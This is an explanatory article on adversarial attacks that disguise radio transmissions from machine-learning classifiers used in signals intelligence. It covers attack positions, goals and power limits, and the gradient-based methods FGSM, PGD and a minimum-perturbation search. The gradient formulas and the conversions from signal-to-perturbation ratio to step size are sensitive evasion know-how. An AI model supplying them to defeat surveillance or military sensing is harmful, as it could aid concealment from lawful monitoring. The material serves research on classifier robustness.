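# Adversarial attacks on AI-enabled signals intelligence

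## What does a signals intelligence system record, and what do its classifiers decide?

Adversarial attacks on AI-enabled signals intelligence are deliberate changes to radio transmissions that cause a machine-learning classifier to misclassify them. The collector, a party that intercepts and records signals meant for someone else, uses the classifier to identify what kind of signal each one is and which device sent it. The emitter is both the transmitter whose signals the collector records and the party that operates it. In most of the research, the emitter is the attacker, and it wants to keep reaching its intended receiver while the collector draws a wrong conclusion.

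Signals intelligence (SIGINT) is intelligence drawn from intercepted electronic signals. In the United States it is the job of the National Security Agency (NSA), whose *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* lists communications systems, radars and weapons systems among the sources. Communications intelligence (COMINT) comes from messages between people or machines, while electronic intelligence (ELINT) comes from signals that carry no message, mainly those from radars. *Electronic Intelligence (ELINT) at NSA* (Bernard, 2009) classes signals that contain speech or text as COMINT rather than ELINT. The U.S. Air Force doctrine publication *AFDP 2-0 Intelligence* adds a third branch for telemetry and other instrument signals from foreign missiles, aircraft and vessels.

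An intercepted conversation can expose plans and intentions if the collector can read it. Encryption often prevents that, but the collector can still record what sort of radio sent the signal, from where, and how often. A radar signal carries no message, so these external features are all there is to collect. Analysts use technical ELINT to work out how a radar's signal is built, what modes the radar has and which weapon it serves. They use operational ELINT to find where the radars are and how their operators use them, and to produce the electronic order of battle, roughly a map of who has which emitters where. Bernard gives an early case from 1943, when an American B-24 bomber flew over Kiska, in the Aleutian Islands, to map the Japanese radars there.

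### How a radio signal carries data

A transmitter sends data by varying a carrier wave, which is a steady oscillation at one frequency. The scheme for varying it is called modulation. A digital receiver compares the incoming wave with its own oscillation and records two numbers at each instant. The in-phase part, I, measures how much of the wave lines up with the receiver's oscillation, and the quadrature part, Q, measures how much lines up with the same oscillation shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Engineers treat the pair as one complex number, I + jQ, so the sample 0.6 + 0.8j stands for a wave of amplitude 1 and phase 53 degrees. A stream of these IQ samples keeps all the amplitude, frequency and phase information in the recorded band, so an analyst can try a different analysis later.

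Two modulations serve as examples throughout. In binary phase-shift keying (BPSK), the transmitter sends +1 or −1, so each symbol, meaning each setting of the wave, carries one bit. In 16-QAM (quadrature amplitude modulation with 16 points), I and Q each take one of four values, which gives a grid of 16 points and four bits per symbol. At 1,600 symbols a second, BPSK carries 1,600 bits a second and 16-QAM carries 6,400. But the points of 16-QAM are closer together. If both signals have an average power of 1, neighbouring 16-QAM points are only 0.63 units apart, compared with 2 units for the two BPSK points.

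Radio engineers compare powers in decibels (dB), defined as $10 \log_{10}(P_1/P_2)$. Ten times the power is 10 dB, a hundred times is 20 dB, double is about 3 dB, equal powers give 0 dB, and a tenth is −10 dB. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power at a receiver, usually expressed in decibels. For example, 2 picowatts of signal and 0.1 picowatts of noise give a ratio of 20, or 13 dB.

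The bit error rate (BER) is the share of transmitted bits that the intended receiver gets wrong, so three wrong bits in 10,000 make a BER of 0.0003. How much noise a link can tolerate depends heavily on its modulation. At an SNR of 10 dB per symbol, with Gaussian noise, perfect receiver timing and no error-correcting code, the textbook formulas give about 4 errors per million bits for BPSK and about 6 per hundred for 16-QAM. Modulation matters in the same way when an emitter deliberately adds something to its own signal, because the addition uses up some of its intended receiver's margin against noise.

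### From the antenna to an identified signal

Civil regulators collect signals to track down unlicensed or interfering transmitters. *Technical identification of digital signals* (2017), a public recommendation from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes the collection chain step by step. Intelligence collectors have different targets and laws, but their signal processing is much the same.

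The antenna picks up everything in its band. The receiver tunes to a centre frequency and filters out everything outside the span of interest, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns the rest into IQ samples. The ITU text specifies at least 14 bits of resolution (about 16,000 levels) and more than four samples per symbol. For a GSM mobile phone signal, with about 271,000 symbols a second, that is over a million samples a second. The recording can last just a few milliseconds for a wideband signal, or a few seconds for a narrowband one.

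Next the collector has to detect the signal, typically by finding a frequency where the power rises above the noise, and isolate it in time and frequency. Then it classifies the signal. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) model an eavesdropper this way in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*. They stress that, unlike the intended receiver, the eavesdropper is not synchronized with the emitter and knows very little about the transmission in advance. A BPSK symbol transmitted as +1 may therefore reach the collector rotated by 30 degrees, as 0.87 + 0.5j, and the collector's sampling instants may fall between symbols.

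Once the collector has a class for the signal, it can choose a matching demodulator and try to recover the bits. It can also locate the emitter by taking bearings from several places and finding where they cross, or store the recording and its label for comparison with later intercepts.

The ITU text follows one real signal through most of the processing. The signal was weak, with its carrier reaching the receiver at about 0.04 picowatts, and the SNR was about 11 dB. Recognition software split the recording into 114 blocks and labelled each one separately. It labelled the first 61 as noise or a bare carrier, because the recording had started before the message did. After that, the labels settled on frequency-shift keying, in which the transmitter signals bits by switching between frequencies, at 1,600 symbols a second. A demodulator with those settings processed 3,000 symbols with errors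 below 1%, measured as each symbol's distance from its ideal position. The centre frequency, bandwidth, modulation and symbol rate together suggested a paging system. The analyst tried two common paging formats, and only one produced readable output.

Each of these steps depends on the one before. If the modulation is wrong, the demodulator produces unusable output and the decoder can't recover anything from it. An operator can go back and try again, and the 2017 ITU text was still written for an operator at most stages, because most systems did not identify digital signals automatically. As more of the chain runs without an operator, the result depends more on the classifier's first answer.

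### Three decisions

The most studied classification task is identifying a signal's modulation or, a step further, its protocol. The classifier outputs a label such as "BPSK", "16-QAM" or "GSM base station". Analysts use the label mainly to choose which demodulator to load. They also use it for triage, setting aside signals that match a licensed service in its usual band and looking further at those that match nothing.

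The useful label for a radar signal is the type of radar that sent it. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual method, which is to recognise how the radar modulates its pulses and infer the radar type from that. Analysts also use the timing and other measurements of the pulses. The type matters because particular radars are used with particular weapons. Designers start from such data when they build jammers, other countermeasures and radar warning receivers, which American B-52 bombers carried in the Cold War. NSA's *Technical Signals Intelligence* describes the aim as identifying a foreign weapon, air or space system, its status and how its owner is using it. A wrong type label could therefore cause a wrong warning in a cockpit, or a wrong entry in an order of battle that planners rely on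 for months.

Specific emitter identification, also called radio-frequency fingerprinting, identifies individual devices. Two radios of the same model, sending the same message with the same modulation, still produce slightly different signals because of small imperfections in their hardware. Huang and colleagues list this as a separate task, in which the collector usually already knows the signal type and wants to know which unit sent it. An analyst can then tell whether two intercepts a week apart came from one transmitter that moved or from two, which affects both the number of transmitters counted and how their movements are tracked. Flowers and colleagues name avoiding this kind of tracking as one reason an emitter might attack a classifier.

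An error in one decision does not necessarily cause errors in the others. An emitter that disguises its 16-QAM signal as BPSK may still be identifiable by its fingerprint, and if it forges the fingerprint instead, its modulation may still be recognizable as 16-QAM.

### Older classifiers and learned ones

A likelihood test is the classical way to decide on a modulation. For each candidate $Q_k$ on a list, software computes how probable the recording $\mathbf{r}$ would be if the emitter had used that modulation, and picks the best:

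$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q_k} \, p(\mathbf{r} \mid Q_k)$$

If all the candidates are equally common and the probabilities are right, no other rule makes fewer errors. But the probabilities are hard to obtain because they depend on the channel, noise level, timing error, phase rotation and frequency offset, none of which the collector knows. Huang and colleagues describe the resulting calculations as intractable and computationally demanding, and the methods as fragile when the scenario changes.

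Hand-designed features avoid most of that work. BPSK symbols, for example, are +1 and −1, perhaps all rotated by some unknown angle. Squaring them removes the difference between plus and minus and leaves a constant value, or a pure tone if the receiver is slightly off frequency. The squares of 16-QAM symbols average to zero, so no such tone appears until the symbols are raised to the fourth power. Engineers built whole classifiers from statistics of this kind, called high-order cumulants, which they fed to a decision tree or another simple algorithm. They used cumulants partly because Gaussian noise contributes nothing to them in a long enough recording.

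These features work less well on similar modulations. At unit power, the fourth power of the symbols averages −0.68 for 16-QAM and −0.62 for 64-QAM, which uses a grid of 64 points instead of 16. A short or distorted recording easily obscures a difference of 0.06, and Huang and colleagues report that cumulants separate these two modulations poorly.

With a signal library, the collector already has a description of the signal it is looking for. A library entry for GSM holds the symbol rate and the length of a time slot, 577 microseconds. Software looks for peaks at those values, and an operator declares a match if they are there. Many standards also contain fixed synchronisation patterns that software can search for directly. These methods work well on standard signals but help little with uncatalogued waveforms.

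Neural networks learn features that engineers would otherwise design by hand. The network receives IQ samples as two rows of numbers, often with little processing beforehand, and training on labelled recordings adjusts its parameters until its outputs match the labels. Huang and colleagues trained eight such networks on three public collections of communication signals from the RadioML family, each with 10 or 11 modulations, and repeated every run with ten random seeds. The best accuracies were 91.59%, achieved by a recurrent network, which reads the samples in order, and 93.45% and 99.07%, both achieved by a hybrid of convolutional and recurrent layers. The networks are small, with about 72,000 to 3.1 million parameters, and the largest gave disappointing results on these data.

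Each of those percentages comes from the best network at its best SNR, 12 dB for the first collection and 18 dB for the others, and accuracy drops as the noise rises. At 0 dB, every network confused some 16-QAM and 64-QAM signals, the same pair that the cumulants fail to separate. Nearly all of them also misclassified broadcast FM as a form of AM, which Huang and colleagues attribute to pauses in the speech that both kinds of recording contain. On a separate set of five radar waveforms at −12 dB, correct recognition was usually below 90%.

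A bigger reservation is the data. The RadioML signals are mostly simulated, and the test recordings came from the same collections as the training recordings, so the scores don't measure how a network would perform on a receiver or radio channel absent from the training data. The survey also didn't test older methods alongside the networks, on the grounds that comparable implementations are often unavailable. Published results for feature-based methods can look just as high (at least 98% at 5 dB in a study from 2000), but that study covered only four modulations. Networks do seem to handle longer lists of modulations with less manual design, but how much more accurate they are on real intercepts is much less clear.

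Learned classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained classifier gets them wrong. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower its error on fixed recordings, while an attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts a recording to raise the error. The change, called a perturbation, can be small because it is concentrated in the directions where the network's output is most sensitive. Random noise of the same power spreads over all directions, so little of it falls in those. In one example from Flowers and colleagues, the network no longer labels a BPSK signal as BPSK after a perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power (10 dB below it) is added directly at the classifier's input. The perturbation's amplitude averages about a third of the signal's, whereas a BPSK symbol has to move by its full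 amplitude before a synchronised receiver reads the wrong bit.

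## How does this threat differ from an attack on an image sensor?

Most early research on adversarial examples used photographs. In the usual experiment, the attacker slightly changes the pixel values of a digital picture and passes the result straight to the classifier. An emitter normally can't alter the classifier's input directly. It controls the signal it transmits, but that signal crosses a radio channel that neither side controls before the collector's receiver records it.

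### Three places to add a perturbation

Flowers and colleagues organise their threat model (their account of what an attacker wants and can do) by where the perturbation enters. They consider only evasion attacks, which change a classifier's input after training.

In a direct-access attack, the attacker adds the perturbation to the recording just before it reaches the classifier. The attacker knows exactly what noise and distortion the recording contains and can design the perturbation around them. The perturbation is never transmitted, so the intended receiver notices no difference. But the attacker needs enough access to the collector's system to alter samples in the receiver or in a stored file, and with that much access could probably just change the label. Flowers and colleagues consider direct access less realistic for radio, though useful for testing how badly a classifier can fail.

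A self-protect attack doesn't require breaching the collector's system. The emitter adds the perturbation to its own signal before transmission, so the two arrive at the collector synchronized. The intended receiver also gets the perturbation and has to decode the message despite it.

In a cover attack, a second transmitter sends the perturbation, which mixes with the emitter's signal at the collector. One unit with spare power could cover several small battery-powered radios. But the second transmitter isn't synchronised with the emitter, so its perturbation has to work at any time shift between them. Flowers and colleagues describe this attack but don't test it.

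A simple model shows the difference. Let $x$ be the emitter's signal, $\delta$ the perturbation, $n$ the collector's noise and $r$ what reaches the classifier. The complex number $h$ describes how the path from the emitter weakens and rotates the wave, and $g$ does the same for the path from a second transmitter:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{direct access:}\quad r &= hx + n + \delta\\ \text{self-protect:}\quad r &= h(x+\delta) + n\\ \text{cover:}\quad r &= hx + g\delta + n\end{aligned}$$

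An attacker with direct access can choose the perturbation $\delta$ after the channel $h$ and noise $n$ are fixed, but a self-protecting emitter has to choose it beforehand. If the path rotates the signal and perturbation by 90 degrees, they keep their relation to each other, but the classifier receives different numbers from the ones the emitter planned for. In a cover attack, the two may rotate by different angles, so their relation can also change.

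In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019) use direct editing only as an idealised baseline, which they call an "oracle" scheme, because a transmitter has no access to the noise in the intruder's receiver. An early study by Sadeghi and Larsson used perturbations weaker than the noise, but Flowers and colleagues point out that it implicitly assumed a compromised receiver, since no channel acted on the perturbation.

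### Three goals

An attacker in any of these positions can have one of three goals. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a signal as 16-QAM with 95% confidence. The easiest goal is to lower that confidence, perhaps to 55%, without changing the label. A harder goal is to cause any wrong label, such as 64-QAM. The hardest is typically to cause one particular wrong label, such as BPSK.

What an emitter needs to achieve depends on how the collector uses the label. Any wrong label may be enough to make the collector load the wrong demodulator, but an emitter that wants to pass for a licensed service needs a specific wrong label. Lowering the classifier's confidence without changing the label could backfire, because a low score gives an operator reason to look more closely.

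Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, give the example of a reactive jammer, which listens first and transmits interference only when it recognises a worthwhile target. Many data packets open with a short BPSK section, and a jammer that corrupts it destroys the whole packet. The emitter therefore disguises its BPSK as another modulation, such as QPSK, which uses four phases instead of two.

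The attacker's positions and goals make nine combinations. Flowers and colleagues tested two of them, the direct access and self-protect positions, each with the goal of causing any wrong label. Both tests were white-box, meaning the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, including its learned parameters.

### What limits the perturbation

In image research, the usual limit on a perturbation is human perception. A person should still read the altered stop sign as a stop sign while the classifier outputs "yield". Radio papers have adopted the same language. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025), which is about modulation classifiers, still describes the perturbation as "imperceptible to humans". But people don't normally look at raw IQ samples, and visual similarity doesn't help the emitter. Hameed and colleagues instead limit the perturbation so that the intended receiver can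 decode the message.

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller proposed that a perturbation of a communication signal is imperceptible if the receiver can filter it out or correct it, so that the bit error rate stays close to that of the unmodified signal. For radar, they suggested a similar definition based on the trade-off between detections and false alarms. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a survey of machine learning on radio signals, also treats perceptibility as something a machine defines.

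Power is the other limit. The signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) is the signal's power divided by the perturbation's, in decibels, so a lower SPR means a stronger perturbation. Suppose an emitter already transmits at full power and its intended receiver gets an SNR of 10 dB. To add a perturbation at an SPR of 10 dB, the emitter has to divert an eleventh of its power from the signal. If the intended receiver doesn't know about the perturbation, it acts roughly like extra noise. The ratio of signal to noise plus perturbation is then about 6.8 dB, down from 10 dB, mostly because of the added perturbation and only slightly because the signal is weaker.

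The perturbation also seems to be larger than in images. At an SPR of 10 dB, the direct-access attack by Flowers and colleagues changed each input value by about 0.079, compared with 0.007 in a well-known attack on a photograph of a panda. They warn against comparing the two directly. The image classifier had at least 196,608 input values and the radio classifier had 256, so the panda attack could combine the effects of far more small changes.

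This threat differs in kind from an attack on an image sensor because the signal must also reach an intended receiver. A person who edits an image file doesn't need anyone else to extract a message from it. A self-protecting emitter does, and every perturbation it sends also reaches the intended receiver, where it can interfere with the message. Directional antennas could reduce this problem. Flowers and colleagues note that a second transmitter could aim its energy at the eavesdropper and away from the intended receiver. It would have to know where the eavesdropper is, though, and a collector that only listens doesn't reveal its position by transmitting.

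### Cameras have a channel too

So far the comparison has been with edited image files, but image research also covers physical attacks. Someone who wants to hide a vehicle from an aircraft can't edit the aircraft's pictures either. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (den Hollander et al., 2020) reserves the term "real-world attack" for changes to the object or scene in front of the camera. A printed patch on a car roof is the closest image counterpart to a self-protect attack.

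Anyone looking at the photograph can see these patches, and their limits are physical. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals using only colours their printer could reproduce, at a size that fits on a flat vehicle panel. They also accounted for the camera's resolution. A decal 2 metres wide, with 256 design points across, covers only about 36 pixels when each pixel spans 5.6 centimetres of ground. About seven design points fall within the width of each pixel, so the finest detail averages out.

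In their simulations, the decal succeeded much less often from higher up against one network that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. With the camera pointing almost straight down, the success rate was 69% from 19 to 30 metres up and 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres, based on only 55 to 68 cases each. The success rate also fell from 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Lighting mattered less, with success rates between 11% and 17% in morning, midday and evening light.

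Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them. The attack succeeded in none of the 21 pairs of photographs in the simulated range of heights. With so few pairs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%, and the simulated rate was 12%, so this isn't strong evidence that the attack fails outside the simulation. They also scored the photographs with an object detector. In simulation, the decal had increased the share of vehicles that any detector missed by at most 2.6 percentage points, compared with a control object of the same size.

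Full-size tests have gone better for the attacker. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a patch on a car's roof with printed strips laid around the car. In edited images, the strips cut the detector's confidence by 86% and the roof patch cut it by 73%. The roof patch did better in photographs taken from about 40 metres up. With a parked car in the sun, it cut confidence by 71–75%, compared with 25–57% for the strips. Woo and Lee credit these physical measurements to earlier work. Any sheet of paper of that size would probably cause some of the drop, since a random pattern on the roof lowered confidence by 29% in the edited images.

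Printed patches also lose much of their effect on the way to the sensor, and the design that does best in digital tests may not be the best once printed. For radio, Flowers and colleagues mention power amplifiers that distort the perturbation, receiver filters that remove frequencies outside the band, and converters that round it to fixed steps. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) assumes an eavesdropper that applies a receiver filter before classifying the signal. The filter removes part of the perturbation, roughly as coarse pixels lose the detail of a decal. Radio also adds timing and frequency errors, which a camera looking at a roof doesn't have in the same form, but both kinds of attack have to get through an imperfect channel.

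Wong and colleagues judged that attacks borrowed from other fields were of limited concern to deployed radio classifiers, because overcoming the channel would take enough perturbation power to degrade the emitter's own message. They also expected attackers to adapt by building knowledge of the channel and of error-correcting codes into their methods, so their judgement applies only to the attacks of 2020.

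An attacker who controls the emitter has a large advantage over one who prints a decal. The first attacker generates the entire wave and knows exactly what it will carry, so they can compute a new perturbation for every message. A decal is fixed once printed and has to work from many heights and angles. It also covers only part of the picture, whereas a radio perturbation adds to the signal whenever the two overlap. This gives the attacker finer control, but the perturbation also disturbs the samples that the intended receiver needs.

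Processing after the classifier can also affect whether an attack succeeds. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial driving systems and found that some worked every time against certain functions, but that overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many of these systems use spatial memorisation, which keeps track of signs they have already detected. A collector can do something comparable by classifying many blocks of one transmission and combining the labels, as in the 114-block ITU example. An emitter would then have to cause the same error often enough to change the combined result.

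### Checking the input, and which mistakes come easily

A person can check a suspicious photograph at a glance, but checking a radio signal takes more time and training. IQ samples need some processing first, and the choice of plot affects how visible an attack is. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller plotted a QPSK signal before and after an attack, and the I and Q values looked almost the same, while the change in amplitude was easier to see. In a BPSK example from Flowers and colleagues, the I values carry the message, and the perturbation appears as a conspicuous box shape in the Q values. An analyst doesn't normally have a clean copy for comparison, but can try a likely demodulator and see whether the symbols form a sensible pattern.

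The classes also differ in how they relate to each other. Modulations are human designs that form families. Wong and colleagues describe a hierarchy that separates analogue modulations from digital ones, then divides the digital ones by whether they carry symbols in frequency, in phase, or in both phase and amplitude. They report an experiment in which an attack needed more power to move a signal into a different family than into another class in the same family.

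The individual signals that Flowers and colleagues examined fit this pattern. The classifier mislabeled their perturbed BPSK signal, but as another modulation whose symbols are points in the I–Q plane. It labeled their 16-QAM signal as 64-QAM under the strongest perturbation. A perturbation with about a thousandth of the signal's power (an SPR just below 30 dB) was enough to cause an error on the 16-QAM signal, while the BPSK signal required about 3% (15 dB). These thresholds come from one signal of each kind, so their exact values shouldn't carry much weight.

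Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller write that a minimal perturbation can disguise a signal even as one from another modulation family, making BPSK pass for OFDM, a very different scheme that spreads data over many carriers at once. Their experiments didn't test this, because they covered only BPSK, QPSK, 8-PSK and 16-QAM. The main difference from image families, such as the road signs that include both stop and yield signs, is that modulation families have exact mathematical definitions. For an emitter, hiding the precise modulation is therefore probably easier than passing for something unrelated.

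### No answer from a passive collector

Attackers often improve an attack by trying it and seeing what happens. Flowers and colleagues list two sources of such feedback: an "oracle" that returns labels for a limited number of test inputs, and a wireless transmission that the attacker can observe. In earlier work that they cite, an attacker learned about a radio system by watching for acknowledgements, the short messages that confirm a packet arrived. Wong and colleagues add that a radio's decisions about when to transmit could give away information in the same way. The reactive jammer would too, since whether it jams reveals the label it has assigned.

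A collector that only listens does none of this. It sends no acknowledgement, and its label goes into a database or to an analyst. These accounts deal with systems that react, so the lack of feedback from a passive collector is an inference, though it follows almost directly from the meaning of "passive". The emitter might notice a later action based on the intelligence, such as a patrol that turns up in the wrong place, but that would be slow and hard to interpret. A collector that has recognised the disguise also has good reason not to show it.

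An emitter can measure how much the perturbation degrades its own link, because its intended receiver can report bit errors, but it can't measure whether the perturbation fools the collector's classifier. It has to test the perturbation on its own classifier and hope that the collector's makes the same mistake. Attacks without access to the target's parameters are called black-box attacks, and this is a particularly strict case because an attacker facing a passive collector can't even submit test inputs. White-box results, which assume access to the parameters, are therefore better evidence of the classifier's weakness than of an emitter's chance of success.

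Attackers get no feedback on whether they have fooled a signals intelligence system, mainly because the collector is passive and secretive rather than because it uses radio. The owner of a car under a surveillance aircraft gets no feedback either. Image attackers can test their attacks only when they can buy the same product or send pictures to the classifier themselves.

| | Edited image file | Printed patch | Perturbed radio signal | Radio compared with patches |
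|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the signal? | The camera; the attacker edits its output | Light from a scene that the attacker partly controls | The emitter, which generates the whole wave | Different in kind |
| What limits the perturbation? | Human perception | Printable colours, panel size, camera resolution | Transmit power and BER at the intended receiver | Different in kind |
| What lies between attacker and classifier? | Nothing | Distance, angle, light, camera | Channel, noise, filters, timing and frequency errors | Different in degree |
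| Does the attacker see the result? | Often | Only with access to the system | Not if the collector is passive | Different in degree |
| Can a person check the input? | At a glance, but the change may be invisible | At a glance, and the patch is visible | With plots or a trial demodulation | Different in degree |
| How do the classes relate? | Loose groups | Loose groups | Families with exact definitions | Different in degree |

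### A recording can be classified again

An emitter that deceives today's classifier may not deceive a later one. Once the collector has stored the IQ samples, it can run any newer classifier on them, or several different ones, but the emitter can't change the perturbation in those samples.

The argument comes from research on photographs. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, studied tools that alter the pictures people post online. These tools are meant to make facial recognition models that later train on the pictures fail to recognise the same people in unaltered ones. One of them, Fawkes, appeared in July 2020 and had half a million downloads by the following April. By then it was already ineffective against MagFace, a recognition model from March 2021. Whoever collected the altered pictures could wait for a better model,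 and users could no longer change the alterations in those pictures.

That was an attack on training data. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that in ordinary evasion the order is reversed, because the defender has to commit to a classifier before the attacker adapts to it. A signals collector can face both situations. When it has to label a signal immediately, its classifier is already in place, and the emitter can adapt to it if it knows enough about the classifier. When the collector goes back to a stored recording, the emitter can no longer change the signal. This extension of the argument to radio is an inference, not based on a radio experiment.

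Reanalysis might not help the collector much. It requires the signal samples themselves, not just their labels, and a collector that monitors thousands of channels will probably discard most of what it receives. At four samples per symbol and four bytes per sample, one GSM channel fills about 370 gigabytes a day. A newer classifier may also be fooled, since perturbations designed for one model often work on another. Somebody also has to decide to reanalyze the signal, which is least likely when the first classifier assigned the wrong label with high confidence.

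Correcting a misclassification the next day is too late to help a pilot who needed a radar warning within seconds, or a jammer that has already let a packet through. The correction could still fix an order of battle, or link a transmitter to intercepts from years earlier. An emitter that only has to go unrecognised for a few minutes therefore has a much easier task than one whose recordings have to mislead every classifier the collector ever runs on them.

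## How is a misleading change to a signal computed, and what must the emitter know?

An attacker computes a perturbation using the same loss function that engineers use to train the classifier, $L(f(\theta, x), y)$, which rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. Here $x$ is the recording, $f$ is the network, $\theta$ stands for its learned parameters and $y$ is the correct label. The attacker adjusts $x$ to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts $\theta$ to lower it.

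To raise the loss, the attacker has to know which way to change each number in the recording. This information is in the gradient, written $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry for every input value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. If the entry for one I value is 3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. A recording of 128 IQ samples has 256 input values, so its gradient has 256 entries, and standard machine-learning software computes all of them in one backward pass through the network.

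### Changing every value once

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from image research, changes every input value once, by the same amount:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(\theta, x), y)\big)$$

The altered recording is $x^*$. The sign function replaces each gradient entry with +1 or −1, and the step size $\epsilon$ sets how much each value changes. For example, gradient entries of 3, −0.2 and 0.01 produce changes of $+\epsilon$, $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$.

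Each change is small, but they all push the loss in the same direction. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of its 256 input values by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, adds the results and decides from the total. With a step of 0.079, FGSM shifts the total by 256 × 0.05 × 0.079, or about 1. Random noise of the same power pushes some terms up and others down, so the total typically shifts by about 0.06. The noise would need 256 times the power, or 24 dB more, to have the same effect.

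An emitter has a power budget rather than a step size, and Flowers and colleagues worked out the conversion. FGSM moves both the I and the Q value of every sample by $\epsilon$, so the perturbation's power is $2\epsilon^2$ per sample. With 8 samples per symbol, that makes $16\epsilon^2$ per symbol. If the signal has an energy of 1 per symbol, an SPR of 10 dB leaves 0.1 for the perturbation, so

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{0.1}{16}} \approx 0.079$$

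For any SPR, and $n$ samples per symbol, the formula is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{10^{-\mathrm{SPR}/10}}{2n}}$$

The step size means little without the signal's scale. If the software scales recordings to an average energy of 1 per sample rather than per symbol, the same SPR of 10 dB gives a step of 0.224. Krunz, Zhang and Ditzler (2022) needed different ranges of $\epsilon$ for the two datasets in *Application of adversarial machine learning in protocol and modulation misclassification*, because some signals in one dataset had much smaller amplitudes.

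FGSM limits the change to each value separately, which suits pixels. For radio, a limit on total power makes more sense, and that is what Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, used. They built on the fast gradient method, which drops the sign function and scales the whole gradient instead:

$$r = p \, \frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2}$$

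Here $r$ is the perturbation and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so $p$ fixes the perturbation's total energy at $p^2$. In the example above, 128 samples hold 16 symbols with a total energy of 16. An SPR of 10 dB therefore allows a perturbation energy of 1.6, so $p$ is about 1.26. An FGSM step of 0.079 on all 256 values uses the same energy but spreads it evenly, whereas the fast gradient method puts most of it where the loss is most sensitive.

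### What one step does to a modulation classifier

Flowers and colleagues tested FGSM on RML2016.10A, a simulated RadioML collection of 128-sample IQ recordings in 11 modulations, at SNRs from −20 to 18 dB. This direct-access test added no further noise or channel effects. Their network slides 256 learned filters along the I and Q values separately, combines the two with 80 more filters, and passes the result through a layer of 256 units to 11 outputs, one for each modulation. They held back 30% of the recordings for testing.

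At an SPR of 10 dB, accuracy fell below the 9% expected from random guessing among 11 classes. An attack can push accuracy below chance because it steers the network away from the correct label. Gaussian noise had to be 8 dB stronger to reduce accuracy as much, which is about 63% of the signal's power instead of 10%. FGSM still reduced accuracy more than noise did at 30 dB, where the perturbation has a thousandth of the signal's power.

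The 8 dB advantage is large, but well short of the 24 dB in the simple example. One likely reason is that the gradient is accurate only near the original recording. A real network's response is nonlinear, so directions that raise the loss at first may not keep raising it over a step of this size.

Flowers and colleagues also tested whether longer recordings make a network safer. They simulated a second set of signals with five modulations and trained three copies of the network that differed only in input length, at 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, the 512-sample network was the most accurate. The 256-sample network overtook it once the SPR dropped below 55 dB, at which point the perturbation has about three millionths of the signal's power. Below 15 dB, the shorter a network's input, the more accurate it was.

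The simple classifier shows why this could happen. At a given SPR, the step size is the same for any recording length, but a longer recording has more values to change. If the weights stay the same size, doubling the length doubles the shift that FGSM causes, while the shift from random noise grows by only about 40%. A collector that uses longer recordings to classify ordinary signals better may therefore make its classifier easier to attack. But the comparison covers only one network design and three recording lengths.

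### Finding the right amount and direction

A more powerful perturbation doesn't always help the attacker. Flowers and colleagues increased the perturbation's power on a single 16-QAM signal and tracked the network's scores for the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label. The wrong label's lead didn't keep growing, and it was small at the highest power. The most effective power also differed between modulations.

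Sadeghi and Larsson's white-box algorithm searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the network mislabel the signal. For each possible label, it computes the direction that lowers the loss for that label, which makes the network more likely to choose it. It then tries a perturbation of half the maximum length in that direction. If the network still gives the correct label, the algorithm tries a longer perturbation, and otherwise a shorter one, halving the remaining range each time. With a maximum length of 1.26 and a precision of 0.01, this takes seven trials per label. The algorithm then keeps the direction that needed the least power.

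They ran it on RML2016.10A, against a network with nearly the same design as the one Flowers and colleagues later attacked. At all three SNRs they tested, the network misclassified every signal when the perturbation was as strong as the noise already in the recording. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation that strong has an SPR of 10 dB. Perturbations much weaker than the noise still reduced accuracy considerably. These results, like those of the FGSM test, are for direct access.

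Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a better direction by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(\theta, x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the recording after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the size of each small step. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to that limit. Although the method's name includes "descent", the attacker is trying to raise the loss.

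*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used ten PGD steps with $\alpha = \epsilon/4$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, each step is 0.025. A value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. Another value may move back when its gradient changes sign, which can't happen in FGSM's single step. Because no value can pass the limit, PGD needs no more power than FGSM at the same $\epsilon$. It usually does more damage, but each perturbation takes about ten times as much computation.

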